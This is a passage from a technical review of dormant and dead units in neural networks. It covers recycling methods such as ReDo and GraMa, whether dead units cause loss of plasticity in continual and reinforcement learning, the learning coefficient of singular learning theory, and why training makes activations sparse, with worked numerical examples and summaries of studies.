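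The dead unit max(0, x − 5) outputs zero on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the redraw turns it into max(0, 0.5x), it outputs 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the network's predictions stay the same. The outgoing weight's gradient on each input, δ·z, is no longer zero, so the next update can change that weight. Once it has changed, the incoming weights receive gradients too. If ReDo also set the incoming weights and bias to zero, both gradients would be zero and the unit would stay collapsed. A recycled unit starts as an active unit with zero outgoing weights, which adds q/2 to the learning coefficient, while a dead unit adds nothing.

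With τ = 0, recycling does not change the network's outputs on the batch. With a positive τ, it may remove a useful unit, because a unit with low activation can still have a large outgoing weight. Sokar and colleagues expect this harm to be small, and in most of their experiments τ = 0.1 gave better results than 0 or 0.025. Resetting the outgoing weights to random values worked less well than setting them to zero, because the random values disturbed the network's output.

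The main evaluation covered 17 Atari games. Ordinary DQN's performance collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, while DQN with ReDo avoided the collapse and benefited from the extra updates. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed weight decay and periodic resets of a late layer. To check that the choice of units matters, the experimenters recycled the same number of units either at random or from among the most active, and performance collapsed in both cases.

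On simulated robots, ReDo maintained SAC's performance but did not improve it. Sokar and colleagues suspected that the networks had more capacity than they needed, so they trained narrower ones on the four-legged Ant robot. The average return was higher with ReDo at half the usual width (4,472 versus 3,964) and at a quarter (2,115 versus 2,016), but both differences are within the reported uncertainty.

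### Gradients instead of activations

Newer agents often use networks with features that make a unit's activation a poor guide to whether it can still learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) identify three such features in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. If a unit outputs 0 and the connection carries a 3, a dormancy score computed after the addition uses the 3 instead of the unit's own output.

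Normalisation layers also change what the score measures. Suppose four units have the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 on some input. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the unit that was at 0 is now as far from zero as the unit that was at 6.

With activation functions other than ReLU, an inactive unit does not necessarily have zero gradient. A leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of a negative weighted sum, often 1%, so a unit that is always on the negative side can have a very low score and still receive gradients. This complicates Sokar and colleagues' finding that leaky ReLUs only slightly reduced the number of dormant units. With tanh, a unit can instead look fully active but hardly be able to learn, because the function's output levels off at 1. At a weighted sum of 5, the output is 0.9999 but the slope is only 0.0002.

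Liu and colleagues' measure, GraMa, keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces the activation with the size of the gradient. It divides a unit's average gradient size by the average for its layer and counts the unit as inactive if the result is at or below a threshold. Their formula takes the gradient with respect to the unit's output, but their proof that GraMa catches every ReLU unit with a dormancy score of zero uses the gradient before the ReLU. Only the gradient before the ReLU works, because it is always zero for a dead unit. The gradient at the output of a dead unit with outgoing weight a is δ·a, which is usually not zero.

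When the gradient is taken there, GraMa also flags active units whose outgoing weights are zero, including units that ReDo has just recycled. A low GraMa score may mean only that a unit has little left to learn, as with the leverage scores under Muon.

In experiments with BRO-net, an agent with residual connections and layer normalisation, ReDo missed many units with small gradients and reset others with large gradients. ReGraMa, which recycles units in the same way but selects them by gradient, achieved higher returns on four tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, with four seeds each. In a plain ReLU network that learned CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the two methods helped about equally. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 units with low gradient scores and found that none rose above the threshold again. They tested only three types of architecture.

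Later papers propose other measures. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recycle a unit only if its activation score and its gradient are both low. They use the gradient of the network's outputs rather than of the loss, so small errors alone do not make a unit look inactive. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, study teams of cooperating agents and divide the gradient of a unit's incoming weights by the size of those weights. During training, the share of units with a low ratio changed differently from the shares found using the dormancy score and GraMa. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, use a ReLU unit's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active.

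The rescaling symmetry affects these measures differently. The table shows what happens to one unit, before any division by the layer average, when its incoming weights and bias shrink by a factor of 100 and its outgoing weights grow by the same factor.

| Measure | Quantity for each unit | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dormancy score | size of the activation | 100 times smaller |
| GraMa | size of the gradient at the weighted sum | 100 times larger |
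| Stagnant-neuron score | gradient of the incoming weights divided by their size | 10,000 times larger |
| Firing rate | share of inputs on which the unit is active | none |

Rescaling changes every measure except the firing rate. Requiring both a low activation and a low gradient gives some protection against this, because rescaling that lowers one raises the other.

The firing rate also identifies ReLU units that are active on every input and therefore linear, which the dormancy score does not. Robine and colleagues applied ReDo to networks trained on a long sequence of image classification tasks. On pairs of ImageNet classes, it removed most of the silent units but left many that fired on 75% to 95% of the inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tested. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to learn more and more classes, most units became inactive despite ReDo.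 *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) also reports that methods that strongly suppress dormancy tend to produce more always-active units at first.

Having few dormant neurons does not guarantee good performance. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), agents on a simulated running task received rewards inflated at rates from −5% to 10%. Agents trained at the 10% rate had the fewest dormant neurons and performed worst.

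### The choice of inputs

He and Liu object that the dormancy score depends on the inputs used to compute it. Their agents choose the quality of streamed video according to the available bandwidth. A unit that responds only to fast connections would score zero on a sample of slow ones, and recycling it would erase weights the agent needs when the connection improves. The same problem arises in games, because the states an agent visits change as it learns.

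Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant units with batches of 32 to 1,024 states. This suggests that their samples were large enough, but not that they came from the right states. Norton notes that screens from an agent's own games give higher counts of live units than screens from random play. The count also depends on the rule for calling a unit live. After Norton subtracted the average screen in Pong, 59 to 63 units were active on at least 1% of the screens, but only 38 to 53 had an average output above 0.01.

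### Dormancy and network size

When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers, the percentage of dormant units stayed about the same, so their number grew with the network. Scores improved only slightly.

In large agents that learn from images, many of these units are in the dense layers that follow the convolutional encoder. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) made every layer of an Atari agent four times wider and found few dormant units in the encoder but many in the dense layers. *Impoola* (2025) reports a similar concentration in agents trained with a different algorithm on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games.

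Sokar and Castro reduced dormancy and improved scores with global average pooling, which replaces each of the encoder's feature maps with its average over all positions. For 64 maps of 7 × 7 positions, the next layer has 64 inputs instead of 3,136. Having fewer inputs may help by limiting how far one optimiser step can shift a unit's weighted sum, but Sokar and Castro did not test this.

The concentration is not universal. In an experiment with a trained encoder on Breakout, Norton found a median of 53 live units out of 64 in the first dense layer and 56 in the second, though those networks were much smaller. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) found that as image resolution increased, dormant units also accumulated in convolutional layers that residual connections can bypass. The paper suggests that the network had stopped actively using those layers.

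Removing weights can keep dormancy low even in very large agents. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged a modern actor-critic agent from about 4.5 million to 109 million parameters. In the large dense version, dormant units accumulated in the critic and its gradients shrank. In another version of the same size, they deleted randomly chosen weights before training and never restored them. Dormancy stayed low, gradients stayed larger and returns were higher, by up to 40% on some tasks. The sparsity is in the weights, so each unit can still be active on every input.

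The gradients show the same difference, so the result does not depend only on the dormancy score, which may be unreliable in this architecture with its residual connections and layer normalisation. Deleting weights does not always help, since removing a large share of them at the original size lowered performance.

An agent's network can also grow during training, which makes the percentage of dormant units harder to interpret. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports steep drops in this percentage immediately after each expansion and interprets them as reactivation. But if 40 of 100 units are dormant and the expansion adds 100 active ones, the share falls from 40% to 20% even if all 40 remain dormant. Showing reactivation would require tracking the original units separately.

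## Whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity

Dormant units often accumulate as a network loses plasticity, but this correlation does not show that they cause the loss. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn a new task as well as a freshly initialised network would, and losing it is different from forgetting. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from houses, and then stop signs from school buses. It has forgotten if its accuracy on cats and houses drops, whereas it has lost plasticity if it learns the second task less well than a fresh network would.

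Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the standard demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They formed pairs from 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs and trained a convolutional network to tell apart the two classes in each pair, one pair after another. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The pairs are equally hard on average, so a decline in accuracy means the network is learning less well. On early pairs it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair its accuracy was at best slightly higher than a linear network's, and at some learning rates it was lower.

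One experiment tracked changes inside a network trained on 800 tasks made from images of handwritten digits. Each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of all 60,000 images, and the network, which has three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units, trains on each image once per task. Units were counted as dead if they output zero on a sample of 2,000 images at the start of a task. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Over the same period the weights grew and the effective rank fell, meaning the activations in a layer varied in fewer independent directions. All three changes accompanied the loss of plasticity, so their timing cannot show which of them caused it.

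The remedies that Dohare and colleagues tried on these tasks separate the three changes somewhat. The table compares each method with ordinary training.

| Method | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | kept increasing | lower | less |
| The same penalty plus small random changes to all weights | fewer | lower | almost none |
| Dropout (silencing random units at each step) | about the same | about the same | more |
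| Online normalisation | fewer at first, more later | higher at first, lower later | less at first, more later |
| Adam | about 60%, reached early | large early drop | much more |

The results for Adam and normalisation fit the idea that dead units cause the loss of plasticity. The results for dropout and the weight penalty do not, because dropout made learning worse without adding dead units, and the weight penalty helped even though dead units kept accumulating. In a small regression problem, networks also lost plasticity with five other activation functions, including leaky ReLU, whose gradient is never exactly zero, so dead units are not necessary for plasticity to be lost.

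Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least useful units, at a rate of about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512. It measures a unit's usefulness as the size of its activation times the total size of its outgoing weights. Unlike the dormancy score, this product does not change under the rescaling symmetry. In one experiment, a residual network learned to classify 100 kinds of image, starting with five and adding five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this deficit and left almost no dead units. This is evidence from an intervention, but the method also raised the effective rank and gave the reset units small new weights, so the benefit may not come from having fewer dead units.

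### Frozen and cloned units

Dead units would do little harm if they lacked a gradient only temporarily, so the claim that they cause the loss of plasticity depends on their staying dead. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why units might stay dead. They look for surfaces in weight space that trap gradient descent because the gradient at every point on the surface runs along it. If the surface is flat, like a plane, gradient descent that starts on it stays on it, whatever the step size.

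Their theorem describes two such traps. In the first, some units are frozen, meaning that their activation function has zero slope on every input the network receives. The gradient for a frozen unit's incoming weights is always zero, so training leaves those weights at their current values and can only change the others. A dead ReLU unit is frozen in this sense.

The theorem assumes that the unit is silent on the inputs of later tasks too. It therefore shows that a unit that stays silent cannot learn, but not that a unit silent on one task will be silent on the next. For example, a first-layer unit with weights 1 and −3 on two pixels and no bias is silent when the pixels are 0.1 and 0.9. If the next task swaps the pixels, the unit outputs 0.6. Dohare and colleagues write that a first-layer unit that dies in their shuffled-digit tasks stays dead forever because pixel values are never negative.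 That is certain only if the unit's weights and bias are all zero or negative. If only the labels change between tasks, the gradient can never revive a dead first-layer unit, though a unit in a later layer may still revive as the layers below it change.

The second trap contains cloned units. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases and each has an outgoing weight of 0.5, they produce the same output and receive the same gradients, so every update changes them equally and they remain identical. If their outgoing weights were 0.5 and 0.3, the gradients for their incoming weights would differ and the units would no longer be identical. The theorem also covers larger groups, and requires only that certain sums of weights between groups are equal.

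Cloned units still learn, but only as a single unit would. In a network with one output and p inputs, and with no example on the clones' shared boundary, the pair adds (p + 1)/2 to the learning coefficient λ, the same amount as one unit in use. Clones are easier to rescue than dead units. Joudaki and colleagues widened trained networks by cloning their units, then continued training. The clones stayed identical under SGD and Adam, but in fully connected networks, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. A dead unit with a margin needs a push at least as large as the margin to recover.

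Joudaki and colleagues also claim that the compression that helps a network generalise on one task drives it into these traps. The argument is clearest for clones. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to represent all examples of a class in nearly the same way, and the features it uses become either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, which makes the correlated ones redundant.

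For frozen units, they argue in the opposite direction, starting from a pressure towards more varied features. They define a decorrelation strength between 0 and 1, which measures how much an activation function reduces the correlation between its inputs. For a ReLU with Gaussian inputs, the strength is 0.15 at a bias of 0, where the unit is active on half of the inputs, and 0.83 at a bias of −2, where it is active on 2.3%. But the calculation does not show that training on a task makes biases more negative, and a unit that is active on 2.3% of inputs is sparse rather than dead.

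In their experiments with 40 successive image tasks, the number of dead or duplicate units increased as training accuracy fell in four types of network. This result agrees with the theory, but it is again a correlation.

### A test of the proposed causes

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) set out to falsify the simple explanations of plasticity loss. They trained 128 DQN agents on artificial tasks with ten states and ten actions. The agent sees each state as an image from CIFAR-10 or from a set of handwritten digits. In the first version, it earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the image's class. In the second, the images have random labels, and in the third, only one state offers a reward. In the first two versions, the agent's actions don't affect which images it sees, so only the training targets change.

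Every 5,000 steps, the experimenters paused training and measured plasticity on copies of the network. They trained each copy for 2,000 steps to reproduce a random function of the images and used the remaining loss to measure how well it could still learn. They repeated this with ten functions and compared the results with the size and rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units, which their figure labels "sparsity".

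Each of the four quantities correlated positively with plasticity in some setting and negatively in another. For inactive units, the sign depended on how the task gave rewards. All the correlations were weak, and many were close to zero. Lyle and colleagues argue that a cause should correlate with its effect in the same direction in every setting, and that a quantity whose correlation changes sign can be ruled out as a cause.

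That conclusion is too strong, because a second cause can reverse a correlation. Suppose that every additional 10% of dead units lowers plasticity by 1 point in all settings. If agents with 10% more dead units in one setting also have a smoother loss landscape, and this raises plasticity by 3 points, they will have 2 points more plasticity even though the dead units still lower it. The experiment does rule out that the number of inactive units determines plasticity by itself, which is also how Lyle and colleagues put it in their introduction.

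Their evidence for an alternative comes from the shape of the loss. Later checkpoints learned the random functions more slowly, but without the early plateau at a high loss that one would expect if training had become stuck. They also compared gradient descent with a random walk with steps of the same length. The largest curvatures of the loss on a new task grew much faster under gradient descent, and the gradients of different examples began to conflict. The obstacle here seems to be that the remaining directions are too steep, rather than the flat directions that dead units add. Normalising the layers, which tends to smooth the landscape, was among the most effective remedies.

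Lyle and colleagues also describe a case in which dead units probably do prevent learning. A network memorised random labels for images of digits and was then trained on new random labels. With Adam's default settings, most of its ReLU units soon died and it performed no better than chance, although a fresh network could learn the task. Adam's average of the gradient adapts faster than its average of the squared gradient, so if the gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger, the steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate within a dozen updates. Making the second average adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the collapse. The oversized steps came before the units died, but once most units are dead, gradient descent can change few of the network's weights.

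### Language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same pattern in transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

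Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest deteriorated from the first cycle, while the model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The effects were small. The largest model's score improved by just over 1.5% before it began to worsen. The number of language blocks before deterioration grows as the parameter count to the power 0.83, so doubling the model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating this power law to a billion parameters gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

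Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted dormant units in three of the models, using the dormancy score with a threshold of 0.01. In the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, the share of dormant units rose, mostly within a single layer. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million model became dormant. The 12-million model lost the most plasticity of the three, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even as the model continued to deteriorate. The size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention heads were not consistently related to the loss of plasticity either.

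The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the loss evidently does not require abrupt changes of task. Sokar and colleagues, however, attribute dormancy in reinforcement learning mainly to changing targets.

### Predicting plasticity

Even if dormant units do not cause the loss of plasticity, their number could still be a useful warning sign. In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) compared this number with local redundancy, a new measure of how many different functions a network can reach in one small gradient step. Local redundancy is the extra loss that a single predictor must incur in the worst case if it replaces all of those functions. This measure is impractical to compute, but Cheng proves a lower bound that needs only one backward pass. The bound is proportional to the average squared size of the gradient on artificial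 inputs labeled with the network's own predictions.

Cheng tested the measures in two ways. In the first, a network with 5.5 million parameters learned a sequence of ImageNet pairs, and Cheng checked how well each measure predicted the average accuracy on the next ten pairs, with the overall trend removed. In the second, Cheng used each measure to select a checkpoint of a forecasting model, then trained that checkpoint briefly on a related dataset.

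| Measure | Correlation with later accuracy | Loss after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 | 0.1937 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.073 | not tested |
| Size of the weights | 0.046 | 0.1968 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.034 | 0.1960 |
| Gradient on the training data | 0.016 | not tested |
| Validation loss | not tested | 0.1952 |

Local redundancy did best in both tests, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in later accuracy, and the share of dormant units explained about 0.1%. Some of the variation is unpredictable because some pairs of classes are much harder than others. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest dormant units was no better than choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. Cheng notes that predicting performance does not establish a cause.

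Local redundancy and the learning coefficient λ are related through the curvatures of the behavioural loss. With labels drawn from the network's own predictions, the average squared gradient is the sum of these curvatures, up to a constant factor. In the regular case, λ is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The two quantities can order networks differently. A network with curvatures of 4 and 0 has a sum of 4 and λ = 1/2, while one with curvatures of 1 and 1 has a sum of 2 and λ = 1. A dead unit contributes nothing to either quantity, but the sum can still rise as units die if the remaining curvatures increase.

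A network can also be unable to learn even when it has no silent units. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have nearly the highest possible rank and yet make no progress under full-batch gradient descent. A similar small example has ten inputs and nine hidden units, all with outgoing weights of zero. Each of the first eight units responds to one input, whose target is 0. The ninth outputs 1 on both of the last two inputs, whose targets are 1 and −1. The errors on these two inputs cancel in the gradient of the ninth unit's outgoing weight, so that gradient is zero, as are all the others. No unit is dormant at τ = 0.1 and the rank is nine, the highest possible, but full-batch gradient descent never changes the weights.

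With batches of a single example, the errors would no longer cancel and this network would start to learn, unlike one made up of dead units. Wang and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gradient on the new task directly, using a score that combines its strength with its consistency across examples. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, this score gives a lower bound on the improvement from one step. On the shuffled digits and the small regression problem, it was more reliable than the earlier measures at ranking checkpoints by their ability to learn. Unlike a count of dormant units, it requires data from the new task.

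### The same flatness on the next task

In singular learning theory, the flat directions of a dead unit make a solution simpler and more probable. When the task changes, the same flat directions can leave gradient descent with a gradient of zero. An example is the one-unit network a·max(0, wx + b) with the inputs x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. In task A the target is always 0, and in task B it is x/2. The table compares two solutions to task A.

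| | Dead unit | Active unit, outgoing weight zero |
|---|---|---|
| w, b, a | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Loss on task A | 0 | 0 |
| λ on task A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss on task B before training | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Gradient for a on task B | 0 | −7.5 |

After 100 examples of task A, the lower λ makes the neighbourhood of the dead solution about ten times as probable under the Bayesian posterior as that of the active solution. On task B, gradient descent cannot move the dead unit. Starting from the active solution, one step at a learning rate of 0.05 raises a to 0.375 and lowers the loss to 0.12.

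A Bayesian learner has no such difficulty with task B, because it reweights all parameter settings and does not have to move from one to another. After 100 examples of task B, the free energy is about 187.5 in the dead region and 4.6 near a solution that fits the data, so almost all of the probability is near that solution. A sampler with constant Gaussian noise does have to move between settings, but it can drift across the flat region. With a step size of 0.0001, it takes about 3,700 steps for the spread in the dead unit's weighted sum at x = 4 to become as large as the margin there. Ordinary SGD cannot drift across the region in this way, because its noise vanishes for a dead unit.

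However, a low coefficient does not always mean poor plasticity. In the earlier network with 20 hidden units, recycling the five dead units with ReDo lets all five learn again but raises λ only from 83 to 85.5, compared with 110.5 when all the units are in use. Learning the next task depends on whether the gradient can move the network out of the flat region, which λ does not measure.

The learning coefficient also depends on the loss, so it must be recomputed when the task changes. But the old weights are usually not at a minimum of the new loss, so the estimator would probably give a negative value. The behavioural loss avoids this problem by comparing the network with its own current outputs. If only the targets change, the behavioural loss stays the same, and λ is still 83 for the network with five dead units. If new inputs wake two of these units, λ rises by 5.5 for each, to 94. The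 coefficient then measures how many independent ways the network can change its outputs on the new inputs, but not whether those changes would help with the new targets.

### The learning coefficient of a reinforcement learning agent

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where dormant units have received the most attention. They replaced the loss with the regret, the difference between the best possible expected return and the agent's own. They proved a version of Watanabe's free energy formula in which λ describes the geometry of the regret. The proof requires certain conditions, which hold, for example, in a deterministic environment where the model can represent an optimal policy.

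The theory was tested on an agent that moves through a small grid to find a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agent typically learned in three phases, and the estimated LLC rose at each transition as the regret fell. The averages are from 25 training runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
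| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

During the third phase, the estimate gradually fell again in every run, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a move towards simpler representations of the same policy. More dead units would produce such a fall, but so would more cloned units or any other increase in degeneracy.

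They also estimated the LLC of trained agents under reward discounts and cheese placements that differed from those used in training. This works because the same policies are optimal in all these settings, so an agent at a minimum of one regret function is also at a minimum of the others. That would not hold for a new task that required different behaviour. Each agent trained under one fixed set of conditions, so the late fall in the LLC does not show whether the agent had become worse at learning new tasks. To find out, one could take checkpoints from before and after the fall, count their silent units, and train copies of each on new tasks, as Lyle and colleagues did.

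## Sparse activity that training produces

Activation sparsity affects the learning coefficient differently from dead units, because when a unit responds to only a few inputs, the network's output on those inputs still depends on the unit's weights.

### A detector for one phrase

In a collection of contracts, the phrase "in accordance" might occur once per thousand tokens, and the next word is almost always "with". Suppose that one hidden unit of a language model outputs 1 at the end of this phrase and 0 everywhere else, and that removing it lowers the model's probability for "with" there from 99% to 1%. The loss at that token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, then rises from 0.01 to 4.61. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is only 0.0046, but the model would now predict the wrong word after "in accordance" nearly every time.

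With enough data, a Bayesian learner would keep the unit too. If the unit sits between two layers of 1,000 units, it adds 1,000 to λ, which raises the free energy by 1,000 log n. It also improves predictions, which lowers the free energy by 0.0046n. The decrease is larger than the increase when n is above about 3.3 million tokens.

The unit's outgoing weights are not flat. Changing one of them by Δ shifts an output of the network by Δ on one input in a thousand, so the average squared change is 0.001Δ² and the curvature (the second derivative) is 0.002. For a unit that outputs 1 on every input, it would be 2. In general, the curvature of an outgoing weight under the behavioural loss is

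2 × (share of inputs that activate the unit) × (mean squared output on those inputs)

For an incoming weight, the last factor becomes the mean square of the input it multiplies, times the squared length of the outgoing weights.

Curvature is only roughly proportional to how often a unit fires, because it also depends on how strongly the unit responds. In the first table of four units, the sparsely active unit responds to one input in four, but its responses are so strong that its outgoing weight has a curvature of 28.9, compared with 10.5 for the ordinary unit.

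The next table shows the value the LLC estimator would return for one outgoing weight, with a million examples and γ = 1. The last column uses the step size and chain length given earlier for the ResNet-18.

| The unit outputs 1 on | Curvature | Adds to λ | Ideal reading | Reading from 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every input | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one input in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
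| one input in a million | 0.000002 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| no input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ideal sampler easily distinguishes the phrase detector from a dead unit, but a short chain can hardly tell them apart. The curvature is so weak that it takes tens of thousands of steps to limit the random walk, so the loss has barely risen when the chain ends.

If a unit rarely fires, a small dataset can also leave some of its incoming weights unconstrained. In 100,000 tokens, the phrase detector fires about 100 times. Those 100 examples can fix at most 100 combinations of its 1,000 incoming weights and its bias, so at least 901 directions stay flat until the unit starts to respond to other tokens. The unit then adds at most 549.5 to λ instead of 1,000.

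### Training without meaningful data

Networks become sparse even when there is nothing meaningful to detect, so units with specific jobs don't fully explain why trained networks are sparse. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023) studied the text model T5 and a vision transformer, both with ReLU units. At the start of training, about 50% of T5's hidden units were active on a given token. By the end, the average was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The vision transformer ended at 6.3%.

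Dead units did not cause this sparsity. In the first such layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of the units were active on less than 10% of 409,600 tokens, but 99% were active on more than 1% of them. Even the least active unit was active on about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four of them. The other layers looked similar.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained the vision transformer without meaningful labels, without natural images, and finally without a dataset small enough to memorise.

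| What they removed | What they used instead | Active units after training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful labels | random labels for 50%, 70% or all of the images | below 10% in every layer, even with all labels random |
| Natural images | images of random pixels | below 10% in every layer |
| Limited data | an endless supply of random images with random labels, none of them repeated | fewer than usual in the first four layers, about 10% to 20% in the middle layers |

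Each change affected the amount of sparsity. For example, the network was sparser with 70% random labels than with the true ones. But activity fell far below the initial 50% in every case, even on an endless stream of noise. Noise contains no phrases or objects to detect, so sparsity alone does not show that units have learned to detect such features. The controls do not show that the sparsity in T5 is useless, since units that became selective for other reasons may still be useful to the network.

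Li and colleagues suspect the dynamics of early training, and they prove a result about the first step. Let h_i be the output of unit i in the last hidden layer, v_i the list of its outgoing weights, and f = Σ_j v_j h_j the network's output. For the loss ½|f − y|², the slope with respect to h_i is

v_i·(f − y) = |v_i|² h_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·v_j) h_j − v_i·y

At initialisation, the outgoing weights are random, with mean zero, and independent of one another and of the target y. The last two terms therefore average to zero. The first term is positive whenever the unit is active, so gradient descent tends to reduce the activations of active units, whatever the labels are. Before the network has learned anything, an active unit mostly adds noise to the output, and shrinking its activation removes some of that noise.

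In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to every hidden layer and trace the effect on the weights. Gradient descent changes an incoming weight by −η (η is the learning rate) times the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum, times the weight's input. Inputs from a ReLU layer are never negative, so a positive slope lowers each of the unit's incoming weights or leaves it unchanged. Lower weights make more of the weighted sums negative, so more units output zero.

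In a five-layer network trained on random inputs and targets, the weights drifted downwards in every layer except the first, whose inputs can have either sign. Most of the drift happened in the first iterations and then persisted. With ReLU, 89% of the activations in GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, ended up at zero. Normalisation that subtracts the mean counteracts the drift, but many recent language models use a version that does not. This may help explain why, as Szatkowski and colleagues note, modern language models become effectively sparse without any sparsity constraint.

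Shvetsov and colleagues also set the sparsity of several networks directly and compared 79 combinations of model and sparsity level. On average, performance stayed nearly flat until about 70% of activations were zero and then dropped sharply, although GPT-nano tolerated about 91%. They conclude that the natural sparsity is useful rather than a defect. Their evidence shows only that moderate sparsity does little harm, not that the task favoured it. The theory also strictly applies only at initialisation, so it does not explain which units stay silent later.

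### Sparsity and curvature

Some researchers attribute sparsity to the tendency of stochastic gradient descent to settle where the loss has low curvature. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, derive an exact relation between the two for a ReLU layer:

average number of active units = S / G

S is the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the layer's incoming weights. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's output and x is the layer's input, then by the chain rule the unit adds g²|x|² to an example's squared gradient length when it is active and nothing when it is silent. S is therefore the average number of active units per example times G, the average of g²|x|² over the active cases. If 100 units are active on average and G is 0.02, S is 2.

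For the usual classification loss, S equals the sum of the layer's curvatures plus a second term, which averages to zero if the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities. With G fixed, halving the number of active units then halves the total curvature. This extends the phrase detector calculation to the whole layer. Because transformers apply the same weights to every token, Peng and colleagues compute S for them as if each token had its own copy of the weights.

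The relation holds at every moment of training, for sparse and dense layers alike, so it does not show that a preference for low curvature causes sparsity. When Peng and colleagues trained vision transformers, the layers became sharper during training, as measured by S, but they also became sparser because G rose faster than S.

Another of their experiments suggests that training favours zero slope rather than zero output. They replaced the usual activation function with one whose flat stretch lies at a nonzero height, and added a modification that strengthens the effect. In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero while at least 70% of the outputs did not. With ReLU, the flat stretch lies at zero, so units with zero slope also output zero.

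### Label noise

Training with wrong labels can also make a network sparser. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) replaced the label with a random one in a fixed share of training steps. They drew new errors each time, so the network could not memorise them. For CIFAR-10 they instead used label smoothing, which spreads a little of the correct class's target probability equally over all classes.

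| Task | Noise | Active units without noise | Active units with noise | Effect on test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nested cubes | 20% random labels | 40% | 20% | error fell from 49% to 21% |
| Handwritten digits | 10% random labels | 25% | 6% | error fell |
| CIFAR-10, last hidden layer | label smoothing of 0.1 | 46.9% | 27.5% | about the same |

Cornacchia and colleagues begin their explanation by proving that a small enough step on a misclassified example shrinks the weights of every layer in a ReLU network, if the biases count as weights on a constant input. For example, a single unit with output wx can predict a label of 1 or −1 by the sign of its output. If w = 1, x = 2 and the label is −1, the output is 2, which has the wrong sign. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step of size 0.1 × 2 in the direction of the label reduces w to 0.8. Label noise keeps producing misclassified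 examples, which would otherwise run out as the network learns.

Meanwhile, in networks with separate biases, the hidden units' biases drift downwards. Together, the two changes make a unit harder to activate. A unit with w = 1 and b = −1 responds to inputs above 1, whereas one with w = 0.5 and b = −1.5 responds only to inputs above 3.

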